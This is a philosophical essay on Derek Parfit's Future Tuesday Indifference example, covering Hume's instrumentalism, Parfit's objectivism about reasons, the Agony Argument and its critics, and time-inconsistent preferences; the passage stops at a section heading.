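# Parfit's Future Tuesday Indifference and whether final desires can be irrational

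## The man who ignores future Tuesdays, and why Parfit calls him irrational

Future Tuesday Indifference is an imaginary attitude described by the British philosopher Derek Parfit in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone with this attitude does not care about the pains or pleasures he will have on any future Tuesday, but cares in the ordinary way about every other day. Parfit used the example to argue that a desire can be irrational in itself, even in someone who has the facts right and reasons well about how to get what he wants. Many philosophers and economists disagree, holding that reason governs only our beliefs and our choice of means, not what we ultimately want. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about artificial intelligence, later used the example when asking whether a highly intelligent agent could have any possible goal.

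Parfit's man is a hedonist who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences. Offered a very painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one next Wednesday, he picks Tuesday. In advance, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the slightest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as anyone would. If his preferences really change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict, a complication that *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) borrows from the philosopher Sharon Street.

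### Three versions of the Present-aim Theory

The Tuesday man appears midway through Parfit's long argument against the Self-interest Theory, on which each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself. Parfit argued against it mainly by developing a rival, the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what he wants or values when he acts. As *Parfit's P* notes, this is a class of theories, and Parfit eventually accepted one of them. The Tuesday case helps explain which one he accepted and why.

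All the versions start from final desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Parfit illustrates the contrast with a man who wants to join a library only because he hopes to meet a beautiful librarian. If he meets her without joining, he has no unfulfilled desire left, because his desire to join was derived from his desire to meet her. Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, the fullest reply to Parfit from the other side, adds that a desire's history does not determine whether it is final or derived. A woman who associates turning on taps with cool drinks might come to want to turn on taps for no further purpose. That desire would be final (Hubin's word is "basic"), whatever caused it.

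On the Instrumental Theory, the simplest version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires, with stronger desires counting for more. The theory gives no grounds for criticising anyone's ends. The classic defence of this position is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature* by the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume held that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood. A passion represents nothing, any more than being thirsty or five feet tall does, so it cannot be false and cannot conflict with reason. He allowed that we can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when a mistake about causes and effects leads us to choose means that will not work. Even then the fault lies in the judgement. A man who longs for a fruit stops longing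 for it once he is convinced that it tastes bad. But if a man has made no such error, Hume thought, his preference is not contrary to reason, even if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Two examples later, Hume describes someone closer to the Tuesday man, who knowingly prefers his own lesser good to his greater.

The Deliberative Theory is more demanding, because a person's reasons depend on what he would want after ideal deliberation, when he knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. The American philosopher Richard Brandt developed this version most fully. With it we can criticise many actual desires, but only those that better thinking would remove. Parfit supposes that, knowing the facts and thinking clearly, he still shares Hume's preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of his finger.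 If he owned a Doomsday Machine and could use it to prevent the scratch, it would be rational on this theory for him to do so.

Neither theory implies that the Tuesday man is irrational. He wants above all to avoid pain on the days he cares about, and booking the operation for Tuesday achieves this, so his instrumental reasoning is faultless. Ideal deliberation would not change his mind, because Parfit assumes that he already knows the facts and is thinking clearly.

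A defender of the Deliberative Theory might answer that nobody who was thinking clearly could have such a preference. Parfit saw two ways to take this. If it is true by definition, the defender has conceded the point, since he must first decide which desires are irrational in order to say what "thinking clearly" means. If it is a prediction about human psychology, it may be false, and it would not be enough even if it were true. A complete theory of rationality should include the claim that certain desires are irrational, if they are, rather than rely on clear thinkers happening never to have them. Hubin, who rejects Parfit's conclusion, agrees that the prediction is beside the point. A man might lose his desire for tripe if he were vividly aware of where it comes from, but this may only show that he is squeamish. We can't learn whether a desire *should* survive reflection by experimenting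 on him.

Parfit therefore moved to the Critical Present-aim Theory. On this version, some desires are irrational in themselves and give no good reason for acting. Others may be rationally required, so a person can be criticised for lacking them. A set of desires can also be irrational even if no single desire in it is, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils the desires that remain once the irrational ones are set aside.

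### The excuses Parfit takes away

Much of Parfit's description of the man rules out possible excuses for his indifference. The man knows that the operation will hurt far more on Tuesday, so he has not misjudged the pain. He agrees that the person suffering on Tuesday will be just as much himself, so he cannot say that the pain will be somebody else's. He knows that Tuesday is part of a conventional calendar and takes its arbitrary name from a false religion, so he is not keeping a holy day or avoiding a curse. He also minds pain in the normal way during each Tuesday, so he cannot say that Tuesday's pains never bother him.

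Just before introducing the case, Parfit lists several reasons a sensible person might give for choosing the worse of two pains. Someone might want to do penance, to toughen himself for later pains, or to strengthen his will by making a hard choice and sticking to it. He might also think that greater suffering brings wisdom. The Tuesday man has none of these reasons, and Parfit writes that his indifference is "a bare fact".

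Hubin explains why this last stipulation matters. If the man believed that Tuesdays were special in some way that made indifference reasonable, his indifference would derive from that belief and a wider desire to ignore special days. The example can test a final preference only if he has no such justification. But this also creates a difficulty for Parfit, because a follower of Hume expects everyone's desires to rest ultimately on preferences that have no further basis.

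### The argument

Parfit was not hostile to odd desires. He thought that our likes and dislikes among sensations could not be irrational: he loved cold showers, others hate them, and many people cannot bear the squeak of chalk though they do not mind very similar squeaks. He defended the whim, borrowed from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, of wanting there to be parsley on the moon. He even defended lovers who leap from a precipice at the height of their ecstasy so that it will never decay, since one can see something in that worth wanting. His standard was that it is irrational to want what is in no respect worth wanting, or what is worth avoiding. The charge is most plausible, he thought, one level up from the sensations themselves, when we choose among possible pains and pleasures. Set out in steps, the case against the Tuesday man is this:

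1. The pain on Tuesday would be worse than the pain on Wednesday.
2. That a pain would fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. The man has no other reason to prefer it.
4. To prefer the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational.

So the man's preference is irrational. Parfit stipulates that the pain the man prefers is worse and that he has no reason to prefer it other than the day it falls on, and hardly anyone will insist that a weekday is a reason for preferring agony. The argument therefore depends mainly on the principle that it is irrational to prefer a worse pain without a reason.

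That principle is milder than it sounds, because Parfit had said he was using "irrational" more broadly than usual. The word ordinarily expresses an extreme criticism, as "wicked" does in morals. In *Reasons and Persons* it means only "open to rational criticism", so Parfit was not claiming that the Tuesday man is mad or cannot think. Such criticism comes in degrees. The more open to it a desire is, the weaker the reason the desire provides, and a wholly irrational desire directly provides none. It may still provide one indirectly. For example, a claustrophobic's urge to leave a room he knows to be safe is irrational, but it makes him hate being there, which gives him a reason to leave. Parfit added that if some of Hume's followers dislike the word but agree that certain desires give no good reasons for acting, the remaining difference is trivial.

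One might also ask which of the man's *desires* is at fault, since he doesn't want pain and only fails to care about it on future Tuesdays. Parfit had earlier imagined someone who simply wants to have sensations at some future time that he will then intensely dislike, with no enjoyment or relief from guilt to make up for them. Hubin complains that Parfit began with desires and slid into talking about "patterns of concern", but he also suggests that a pattern of concern can be treated as a set of desires of various strengths. The man's desire to avoid slight pain on other days is then stronger than his desire to avoid unbearable pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit's Critical theory covers sets of desires as well as single ones, so the shift to patterns of concern does little to weaken his argument.

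### Next year's pains and the neighbours within a mile

Parfit expected the objection that nobody has ever had such an attitude, and that we cannot usefully judge something so bizarre. He replied by comparing it with attitudes that people do have. One extremely common example is the bias towards the near, which means caring more about the nearer future simply because it is nearer. People with this bias will knowingly choose a worse pain in a few weeks over a lesser pain this afternoon, and writers have long argued over whether they are irrational.

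Between this familiar bias and the Tuesday man's, Parfit placed an invented one, the bias towards the next year. A man with this bias cares equally about everything in the coming twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three later weeks as one and a half. Someone whose concern faded smoothly, halving every twelve months, would choose the two weeks, because the ordeals are only two months apart and his discount changes little in that time. (He would count the two weeks as about 1.06 and the three weeks as about 1.42.) The first man's concern drops all at once, and Parfit asks how the fact that a pain will come after 53 weeks rather than 52 can be a reason to care half as much about it.

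Parfit drew the same contrast with our concern for other people. Many of us care more about neighbours, or members of our own community, than about strangers, and few would call this irrational. A man with Within-a-Mile Altruism, however, gives generously after a fire or flood that affects people less than a mile from his home, and does nothing for victims a mile and a quarter away. His concern really does drop at a mile; he has not adopted that limit as a policy to control his giving. Parfit objected to where this man's concern stops. He did not think that people are irrational merely for caring too little about others; a man who cared about nobody else would be deplorable, he wrote, but perhaps not irrational.

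Parfit finds the same fault in all three invented attitudes. The person cares less about some suffering because of a "purely positional" property that draws an arbitrary line, not because the suffering itself is any different. The bias towards the near is also positional, but it draws no such line, because concern falls off in proportion to distance. So in 1984 Parfit could write that it is "perhaps defensible" to treat a pain's remoteness as a reason for caring less about it now. But in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said outright that remoteness is no reason to postpone an ordeal if that makes it worse. To people who thought the Tuesday attitude too crazy to discuss, he replied that it is like our own bias towards the near, only more obviously arbitrary.

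This does answer the charge of uselessness. A strange example can reveal a feature that we overlook in familiar ones, and most readers easily reach a verdict about the mile or the year. Whether it also supplies an argument against the Tuesday man is less clear, and some of Parfit's own work from the same period suggests a difficulty. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) imagined Proximus, a clear-headed man who is biased towards the near. Proximus defends himself by saying that he considers both how bad pains would be and how soon they would come, and takes the worse pain only when its remoteness makes up for its badness. The Tuesday man could defend himself in the same way by appealing to weekdays. In Parfit's view, the best objection to Proximus is that a later pain is no less painful when it comes. But someone else's pain is no less painful either. If the objection were enough by itself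 to show that the Tuesday man is irrational, it would also show that everyone who cares more about his own pain than about a stranger's is irrational, which Parfit was not prepared to say. So he needs the further claim that weekdays, unlike persons, are an arbitrary place to draw the line.

### Do final preferences need reasons?

A follower of Hume can grant that the Tuesday pain is worse and that the man has no reason to prefer it, and still deny that anything is wrong with him. Hubin takes this position, arguing that final desires are by their nature not based on reasons. Our shared physiology and psychology can explain why nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, but that explanation doesn't justify the desire. We should make sure we can give a reason for our own pattern of concern before demanding one from the Tuesday man.

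Hubin also does not accept that the charge of arbitrariness settles the matter. Whose pain it is may be arbitrary from the moral point of view but not from the prudential one. To show that the Tuesday man is irrational, Parfit would have to show that the man's indifference is arbitrary from a standpoint that reason requires him to adopt, and perhaps reason doesn't require us to adopt any. The principle that it is irrational to want what is not worth wanting is, Hubin says, a bald assertion. He agrees that things can be desirable by moral, aesthetic or prudential standards, but anyone can invent a standard that condemns a given set of desires and, if the set is consistent, another that approves it.

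Parfit would reply that what Tuesday's pain will be like gives us a reason to mind it. In the 1995 interview, he said explicitly that the agony's being much worse is a reason not to prefer it. If he is right, there is no reason for the man's preference and a definite reason against it. Parfit thinks the awfulness of a pain counts against it whatever the man now wants, while Hubin thinks it counts only for someone who already wants to avoid that pain. Hubin can also fall back on the claim that a desire for something bad might be mistaken without being irrational, just as a false belief can be reasonable on the evidence. This claim is weaker when the man knows all the facts, and Parfit (2001) later held that what such a person has reason to want is the same as what it is rational for him to want.

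Some philosophers do not share the reaction that Parfit relied on. Shemmer (2013), in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*, describes a "trench war of intuitions" in which one side gives examples of supposedly worthless desires and the other side sees nothing wrong with them. Shemmer mainly cites the political philosopher John Rawls, who found nothing irrational in a life plan centred on counting blades of grass. But Rawls's view does not easily support the man who ignores future Tuesdays. Counting grass makes nobody suffer, and Rawls denied, in a sentence that Parfit quotes, that "mere temporal position" is a reason for favouring one moment over another.

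Shemmer gives a more interesting reason for distrusting the intuition, though he is discussing a related case of Parfit's, a desire for future pain. Most of us have standing commitments that would stop us from treating such a desire as a reason, so it seems to us that nobody could have reason to act on it, but we may be generalising from ourselves. The same could be true of the Tuesday case, though this would explain the intuition without showing it to be false. Parfit's stipulations are also meant to make us judge the man by his own attitudes rather than ours.

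Parfit's more general answer to Hume was that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Hume took reason to be concerned only with truth, and concluded that a desire, which cannot be true or false, cannot be contrary to reason. That conclusion does not follow if rationality can be practical as well as theoretical. Parfit's opponents tend to concede this much. Hubin describes a gambler who is irrational even though his beliefs are in order. He cares only about winning and knows that the events he bets on are independent, yet bets as if they were not. Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, gives the example of someone who wants to buy a Picasso and believes that the painting in front of him is a Picasso, but has no desire to buy it.

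But both examples concern people who fail to pursue what they already want. As Smith observes, one can accept that wanting the means to one's ends is a genuine requirement of practical reason, not reducible to any norm for beliefs, and still deny that anyone is rationally required to want anything independently of his other desires. The Tuesday man fully meets the means-end requirement. So Parfit defeated Hume's argument but not his view, as Hubin also concludes. In 1995 Parfit pressed the comparison with belief further, arguing that if we think there cannot be reasons for caring, we ought to conclude that there cannot be reasons for believing either, and then we might as well give up philosophy and science. This argument works against someone who finds the very idea of a reason too mysterious to accept, but Hubin can reply that truth is the standard for beliefs and that nobody has yet identified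 a standard that final desires must meet.

The 1984 argument therefore only restates the disagreement if it is meant as a proof, because nobody who follows Hume will grant that a final preference needs a reason. It may still persuade people who have never asked whether they believe Hume's view or have only heard it often. Once Hume's own argument has been answered, they have less reason to distrust their reaction to the case. Parfit persuaded the American philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams that ultimate aims can be irrational. But in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), Adams complained that Parfit gives little help in finding general criteria for which ones are. Parfit treats pain as rationally important but would not say the same of, for instance, the smell of eucalyptus. He offers no argument for the difference, and Adams thought that anyone who asked for one would be told to rely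 on intuition.

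## Objective reasons and the Agony Argument

Parfit's later work partly supplies the general account that Adams had found missing. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), and at much greater length in *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that desires, like beliefs, can be assessed by the reasons for and against them. In 1984 he had used the Tuesday man mainly as a counterexample to other theories. On the later theory, the man is at fault because he ignores a strong reason.

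A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of believing, wanting or doing something. For example, the fact that an ambulance might save someone's life is a reason for a bystander to call one. Parfit doubted that anyone could define the idea further, because "counts in favour of" is only another way of saying "is a reason for".

Our reasons for acting depend on the facts, whether or not we know them, while the rationality of our acts depends on what we believe. If a man wrongly believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump. If the canal is frozen, he has a reason not to jump, though it can't influence him until he notices the ice. A patient may have most reason to accept a dangerous treatment that would save her life, yet be irrational to accept it if she doesn't know that it would save her. This difference doesn't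 matter in the Tuesday case, because the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays knows the relevant facts.

### Reasons for wanting

Parfit opposed theories that he called "desire-based" in 2001 and "subjective" in 2011. On these theories, all our reasons for acting depend on our present desires, or on the desires we would now have after ideal deliberation. Objectivists think reasons come instead from the facts that make things worth wanting or avoiding. Parfit held an extreme form of this view, on which desires never provide reasons.

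The claim that desires themselves give us no reasons is hard to believe at first, since we usually have some reason to get what we want. Parfit gave two explanations for this. Most of what we want is worth having, and the facts that make it worth having give us a reason both to want it and to pursue it. Wanting something can also change other facts, as when getting it would give us pleasure or going without it would distract us, and those facts then give us the reason. Subjective and objective theories therefore often recommend the same act on different grounds. They disagree more often about how strong a reason is, which depends on how much we want the thing according to subjective theories, and on how good it would be to get it according to objective theories.

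Parfit thought the deepest disagreement is about reasons for having desires. Suppose that a friend is suffering and you want the suffering to end. On a desire-based theory, you can have some reasons for wanting this. If the suffering ended, your friend could enjoy life again, and your sympathy may be a comfort, both of which you also want. But on such a theory, what the suffering is like cannot give you a reason to want it to end for its own sake. That reason would have to come from a desire, and the only candidate is the desire that needs the reason. Parfit called such reasons "object-given" because they come from facts about the thing wanted, and he thought that all other practical reasons get their force from them.

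Parfit supported this with an argument about where chains of reasons end. On his view, they end at a fact that makes the object of some final desire worth wanting. On a desire-based theory, they end at the final desire itself, which we have no reason to have, so he concluded that such theories are "built on sand". He thought Hume had made a mistake on this point. Hume denied that anyone could give a reason for hating pain, but then wrote that something must be "desirable on its own account", although on his own theory he could say only "desired".

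### Disliking a sensation and minding a future pain

Objectivists need not think that all our attitudes respond to reasons. Parfit still exempted likes and dislikes such as the love of cold showers, now on the ground that the feel of a sensation gives nobody a reason to like or dislike it. Our disliking a sensation makes having it painful or unpleasant. According to *On What Matters*, the bad thing is therefore the state of having a sensation that one dislikes, not the sensation itself.

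We also have desires about being in such states, like the desire to avoid a pain next week. Parfit called these desires meta-hedonic. They can respond to reasons or fail to. If a person will hate a sensation, that is a reason for them to want not to have it.

The Tuesday man's dislikes are ordinary, since he will hate Tuesday's pain when it comes. His fault is a meta-hedonic preference, formed in advance, for a state he will hate over one he will mind only slightly. When Parfit restated the case in 2001, he used "irrational" more strictly than in *Reasons and Persons*, keeping it for desires that are clearly and strongly contrary to reason. He still applied it to the Tuesday man. He judged the bias towards the near less harshly, but still thought it irrational to accept an hour of agony tomorrow to avoid an hour of mild pain now.

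Parfit also uses the Tuesday case against philosophers who judge a desire by the beliefs it rests on. He imagines wanting to smoke to protect his health, because a neighbour smoked until the age of 100. The belief that smoking would protect his health is irrational, but given that belief, the desire makes sense. Now suppose that the Tuesday man irrationally believed that agony on a Tuesday would somehow be unreal. If faulty desires come from faulty beliefs, his preference would be irrational in this version but not in the original, where all his beliefs are true and rational. Parfit thinks this is backwards, because only some such delusion could make the preference rational. He similarly objects to Brandt's test, on which a desire is rational if it would survive a course of "cognitive psychotherapy", because being incurably insane may then be enough for rationality.

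*On What Matters* returns to the case to answer Michael Smith, who had suggested that a subjectivist could criticise the man for drawing an arbitrary distinction. Parfit replied that we can call the distinction arbitrary only if we already accept that we have no reason to care less about a pain because it falls on a Tuesday, but do have a reason to prefer a pain because it is milder. These are claims about object-given reasons, which subjectivists reject.

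The theory depends heavily on distinguishing likings from desires. In 2001 Parfit still counted likings as a kind of desire. In *On What Matters* he denied that they are, and he had good reason to, since if disliking a sensation is a way of wanting something, some desires create reasons after all. He pointed out that we can dislike only a sensation we are now having, though we can want to avoid a future one, and he argued that a dislike, unlike a desire, cannot be fulfilled. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, the most detailed reply to this part of the book, Sobel (2011) answers that such contrasts separate likings from meta-hedonic desires but don't show that likings are not some other kind of desire. It is hard to see what liking one taste more than another could mean other than preferring it for how it feels.

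Even if Parfit is right about the classification, Sobel has found a weakness in the charge that subjective theories are built on sand. On Parfit's own account of pain, we have no reason to dislike the sensation, yet our dislike gives us reasons. He therefore cannot rely on the general principle that an attitude can provide reasons only if it rests on reasons itself. He needs a ground for disqualifying desires in particular, but he offers something closer to a flat denial. In a passage from *On What Matters* quoted in *Parfit on Objective Theories of Reasons* (2011), he grants that it is good to have sensations that we like but insists that "nothing is good merely because we want this thing".

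### Case One

The Agony Argument starts from an imagined person whom Parfit describes in what he calls Case One. This person knows that some future event would cause a period of agony. Even after ideal deliberation, the person has no desire to avoid the agony, and no other desire or aim that avoiding it would serve. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony, and to try to avoid it.
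2. On subjective theories, a person's reasons all depend on their present desires, or on the desires they would now have after ideal deliberation.
3. The person in Case One has no such desire that avoiding the agony would serve.
4. So subjective theories imply that this person has no reason to want to avoid the agony or to try to.
5. So subjective theories are false.

"Agony" here has to mean a state that the person experiences as wholly negative, which is the reading Chappell (2021) recommends in *Parfit's Ethics*. This excludes pains that masochists enjoy.

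The argument improves on the Tuesday case in two respects. The Tuesday man cares about pain on six days of the week, so a critic can accuse him of distinguishing arbitrarily between days, and a subjectivist can hope to explain that charge without appealing to what is worth wanting. The person in Case One makes no such distinction, because they don't care about any future agony. As Chappell observes, the Tuesday man could make his attitudes uniform by ceasing to care about any future agony, but this would make his error worse. The argument's first premise is also easier to accept. It says only that there is *a* reason to avoid agony, which someone might still grant while hesitating to call the Tuesday man irrational.

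Philosophers had long made a similar objection to subjectivism, that it leaves people who do not care about morality with no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept that consequence calmly, but Sobel points out that the parallel consequence about agony is much harder to accept calmly. Hubin, as a Humean, would still have to reject the first premise.

Parfit defended the possibility of Case One against the objection that a state would not be agony unless the person in it strongly wanted it to stop. He replied that this is true only of present agony. Someone can know that they will later be desperate for a pain to end and have no desire now to prevent it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick described such pains as "foreseen but not fore felt". As Sobel says, a vivid impression of the coming pain would usually remove the indifference in real life, but he follows Sidgwick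 in doubting that it always would.

A more promising reply is that the person's future desire for the agony to stop already provides a reason. Parfit answered that subjectivists cannot say this, because their theories count only present desires. He had made the same point in 2001 about a smoker who does not care about her later life and would not care even after thinking it over. If she gets lung cancer, she will have many strong desires that her illness will frustrate. But anyone who gives this as a reason for her to stop smoking now claims that she ought to care about her future whether she does or not, and Parfit counts that view as a value-based theory.

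### The Reasons Transfer Principle

Sobel accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony and denies that subjectivists must say otherwise. They can adopt what Sobel calls the Reasons Transfer Principle, on which a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring that about. When the agony comes, the person in Case One will hate it and want it to stop, and Parfit does not dispute that subjectivists can explain the reason this person will then have. Under the principle, that future reason gives the person a reason now, so they ought to prevent the agony even though they do not yet care about it.

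The same reasoning applies to the Tuesday man. On Tuesday he will have a much stronger reason to escape his pain than he would have on Wednesday, and both reasons transfer to when he books the operation. A subjectivist who accepts Sobel's principle can therefore agree with Parfit that the man has more reason to choose Wednesday, without saying that any final desire is better than any other.

Parfit might object that, on a subjective theory, the transfer principle could bind only people who want to comply with it. Sobel replies that no subjectivist treats every part of the theory this way. The claim that desires provide reasons applies even to people who dislike it, and the standards of ideal deliberation are the same for everyone. Sobel also contrasts the principle with a requirement to help people in distress, which tells us what to care about. The transfer principle applies only if a person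 comes to care about something, for no reason, and it requires them to take account of that concern in advance.

Thomas Nagel had suggested a different difficulty. If I must take account of concerns I don't have now but will have later, why not also of other people's concerns? Sobel answers that a person lasts through time, so their later concerns are as much their own as their present ones, while a stranger's are not. This answer gives identity over time an importance that Parfit had denied it in *Reasons and Persons*, though most people would probably side with Sobel.

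Sobel says that ultimate reasons come only from desires about what is happening at the time of the desire. This is meant to answer the objection that, if future desires can give us reasons, perhaps a man of fifty has a reason to drive a fire truck because at five he longed to do so when he was fifty. The boy's wish was about a distant future, and at fifty the man has no wish to drive the truck, so there is no reason to transfer. The wish to be out of a present agony does give a reason, because it is about what is happening at the time. Sobel admits that the principle needs more work, since it does not settle what to do about desires that we may or may not come to have, or about desires that we now find repugnant, as when someone foresees becoming vicious and wanting to torture people.

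Parfit considers a similar position in *Responses*, a set of replies to critics, when answering the philosopher Julia Markovits. On this view, our well-being consists partly in the fulfilment of our desires, including future ones, and we have reasons to promote our well-being whether or not we now care about it. Parfit classifies this as a subjective theory about well-being combined with an objective theory about reasons. If he is right, a subjectivist who adopts the transfer principle is no longer a subjectivist about reasons.

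Sobel anticipates this and is willing to give up the name. On the resulting view, all our reasons still ultimately come from attitudes that we have no reason to have. Sobel suggests that Parfit's real target is a narrower view than subjectivism, associated with Bernard Williams, on which a reason must be able to motivate the person after sound deliberation. This seems a fair account of what the Agony Argument can achieve by appealing to a person who does not care about their own future. The argument damages theories that consider only a person's present motivation, such as the Instrumental and Deliberative Theories that Parfit attacked in 1984. To refute the broader view, Parfit has to show that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone ever likes or wants.

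### Reasons to want, as well as reasons to act

Chappell thinks the Agony Argument already provides what is needed to do this, because it combines two complaints. The first is that, if subjectivism is true, some possible people have no reason to *act* to avoid agony. Chappell allows that the transfer principle may answer this complaint. The second is that, if subjectivism is true, nobody has a reason to *want* to avoid agony. The principle does not help here, since it concerns what we have reason to bring about. Sobel could extend it, and in places does, by saying that ideal deliberation includes caring now about what one will care about later. We would then have a reason to want to avoid the agony, but it would come from the later desire and not from anything about agony that makes it deserve to be avoided.

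Chappell further objects that, on Sobel's view, future desires give us reasons simply because we will have them, whatever their content. If someone were going to have an equally strong desire to be in agony, without enjoying it at all, that desire would have the same authority over them now as the desire to escape agony has over the rest of us. So would a future desire to count blades of grass like a robot.

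Sobel has a partial defence against the first example. Agony is by definition a state that the person hates while in it, so a desire for agony would have to compete with that hatred. The grass-counter has no such conflict, and a subjectivist must treat this person's aim as no less authoritative than anyone else's. Chappell finds this troubling, but the objection has little force for readers who, like Rawls, see nothing irrational in a life of counting grass.

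Parfit came to put most weight on the objection that subjectivism implies we have no reason to want to avoid agony. Markovits had taken his complaint to be that subjectivism gives the wrong answer about people with very strange desires. Parfit replied that his main objection applies even if everyone wants to avoid agony. We may remember what it was like to be burnt or whipped, but subjectivists have to say that what we remember gives us no reason to want to avoid going through it again. Parfit could find no good explanation of why it would not.

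Markovits had suggested that a desire can be justified by fitting into a coherent web of desires, as some philosophers think beliefs are. Parfit thought the comparison failed. Beliefs that conflict cannot all be true, but desires conflict only in the sense that we cannot fulfil them all. If someone wants to save one person's life and another person's sight, and can't do both, neither desire is any less justified. Besides, the natural explanation of why we should want to avoid agony is that we would be in a state we intensely dislike. It would be odd to say instead that wanting to avoid agony makes our other desires more coherent.

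A subjectivist could accept that there are no reasons for final desires and say that reasons for acting are enough. Parfit thought this amounts to nihilism, since the fact that people care about things is a psychological one and does not show that they have any reason to care. Chappell raises the related puzzle of why we should have a reason to pursue an end we have no reason to want. This is a real puzzle, but subjectivists can point to matters of taste. Sobel has a reason to choose chocolate ice cream over vanilla because he prefers it, and nobody thinks he must first have a reason for the preference. Parfit would say that the reason comes from enjoyment, which brings back the dispute over whether liking something is a way of wanting it.

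In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith attacks the idea of a reason that Parfit's argument depends on. Parfit thinks that being a reason is a basic relation that we cannot define in other terms, and that facts can stand in this same relation to beliefs, desires and acts. Smith argues that reasons for belief do seem definable, because a reason to believe something is roughly evidence that it is true. If reasons for desire are not definable, then "reason" covers two unrelated things, like the concept of being either a number or a dog. Smith therefore thinks that we must either explain reasons for desire in terms of reasons for belief or conclude, with Hume, that there are no reasons for final desires.

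Smith takes a possible explanation from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Many attitudes have conditions under which they are correct. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the person is trustworthy, and a desire is correct if its object is desirable. A reason for an attitude is evidence that its condition holds, so a reason for wanting to avoid agony is evidence that avoiding agony is desirable. This proposal offers a candidate for what Hubin said nobody had found, a standard for final desires that corresponds to truth for beliefs. It is also compatible with Parfit's first premise, and Smith allows that we may well always have a reason to want to avoid agony.

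But evidence that something is worth avoiding is different from what makes it worth avoiding. A doctor's warning is evidence that an operation will be dreadful, but the operation is dreadful because of how it will feel, and Parfit's claim is about the feeling. Smith's proposal also leaves open what it is for something to be desirable. An objectivist can say that agony is undesirable because of how it feels, while a subjectivist can say that it is undesirable because people would want to avoid it after ideal deliberation. The subjectivist would then have to explain why ideal deliberation could not leave someone indifferent to agony.

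## Whether a coherent person could be indifferent to Tuesdays

A subjectivist might explain why Future Tuesday Indifference seems irrational by saying that someone with such attitudes could not be fully coherent. Philosophers call a clash among a person's own attitudes structural irrationality, and a failure to respond to the reasons there are substantive irrationality. If the man who ignores future Tuesdays is structurally irrational, a follower of Hume can call him irrational without accepting that anyone has an objective reason to avoid pain.

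If someone is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, whether his attitudes clash depends partly on whether he minds the pain once Tuesday arrives. Parfit's man does, so we can call him the changeable man. We can also imagine a constant man, who does not care about Tuesday's pain even while he is having it.

### Paying twice for the same appointment

Suppose an operation would cause ten units of pain on Tuesday but only one on Wednesday, and a clinic has booked it for Wednesday. The clinic charges a fee for changing the date, which the changeable man minds as much as half a unit of pain. On Sunday he counts Tuesday's pain as zero and Wednesday's as one, so he pays to move the operation to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he counts Tuesday's pain as ten and Wednesday's as one, so he pays again to move it back. He has the operation on Wednesday, as originally booked, but has paid two fees.

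On Tuesday morning, the following week's Tuesday is also a future Tuesday, so he gives pain on that day no weight. If the clinic offers him that date, he will prefer it to Wednesday. A week later he will pay to postpone the operation again, and he could keep doing so every week for years.

Standard decision theory nevertheless gives no grounds for calling him irrational. Economists usually require only that a person's preferences be complete and transitive, and that he choose what he most prefers. Preferences are complete if he can compare any two options, and transitive if, whenever he ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, he ranks A at least as high as C. At any given moment, the changeable man can rank his plans by adding up all the pain in them except pain on future Tuesdays. This ranking is complete and transitive because it orders the plans by a single number. His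 ranking on Tuesday differs from his ranking on Sunday, but the definition does not require rankings at different times to agree. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue more generally that when a person's preferences change predictably, his earlier and later selves can disagree without either being irrational, just as two people can.

Such preference reversals are also common. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, a person divides the value of money by one plus the number of days he must wait for it. On Monday he would rather have 30 on Wednesday, which he values at 10, than 16 on Tuesday, which he values at 8. On Tuesday he values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15, so he takes the 16.

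The changeable man would never reverse his preference if each day of delay reduced his concern by the same fraction. Suppose each day's delay multiplies a reward's value by δ, a number between zero and one. A day in advance, he compares δX (for X tomorrow) with δ²Y (for Y the day after). When tomorrow comes, he compares X with δY. Dividing the first comparison by δ gives the second, so his answer stays the same. Almost every other way of discounting the future can produce reversals. At midnight, the changeable man goes from having no concern for Tuesday to caring about it as much as Wednesday.

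If the changeable man is irrational because he reverses his decision, then many procrastinators are irrational for the same reason, and his fault has little to do with Tuesdays. He can also avoid paying twice without changing his attitude. If he foresees on Sunday that he will change his mind, he can keep his Wednesday appointment, since the first fee would gain him nothing. Or he can pay the clinic to refuse any later request to move the operation. He will then suffer ten units of pain to avoid one, as he wanted on Sunday. Most people would think this more foolish than losing two fees, which suggests that we object to something other than the lost fees.

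He would have another option if he could edit his own preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy, discussing artificial intelligence, point out that an agent with this ability might make its later selves keep its current weights. A changeable man who did this on a Sunday would become the constant man.

The constant man gives pain on Tuesday a weight of zero and pain on Wednesday a weight of one, whether he is choosing on Sunday or on Tuesday. He might pay once to move the operation to Tuesday, but he would never pay to move it back. If he is irrational, it is not because his preferences change over time.

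### Street's eccentric

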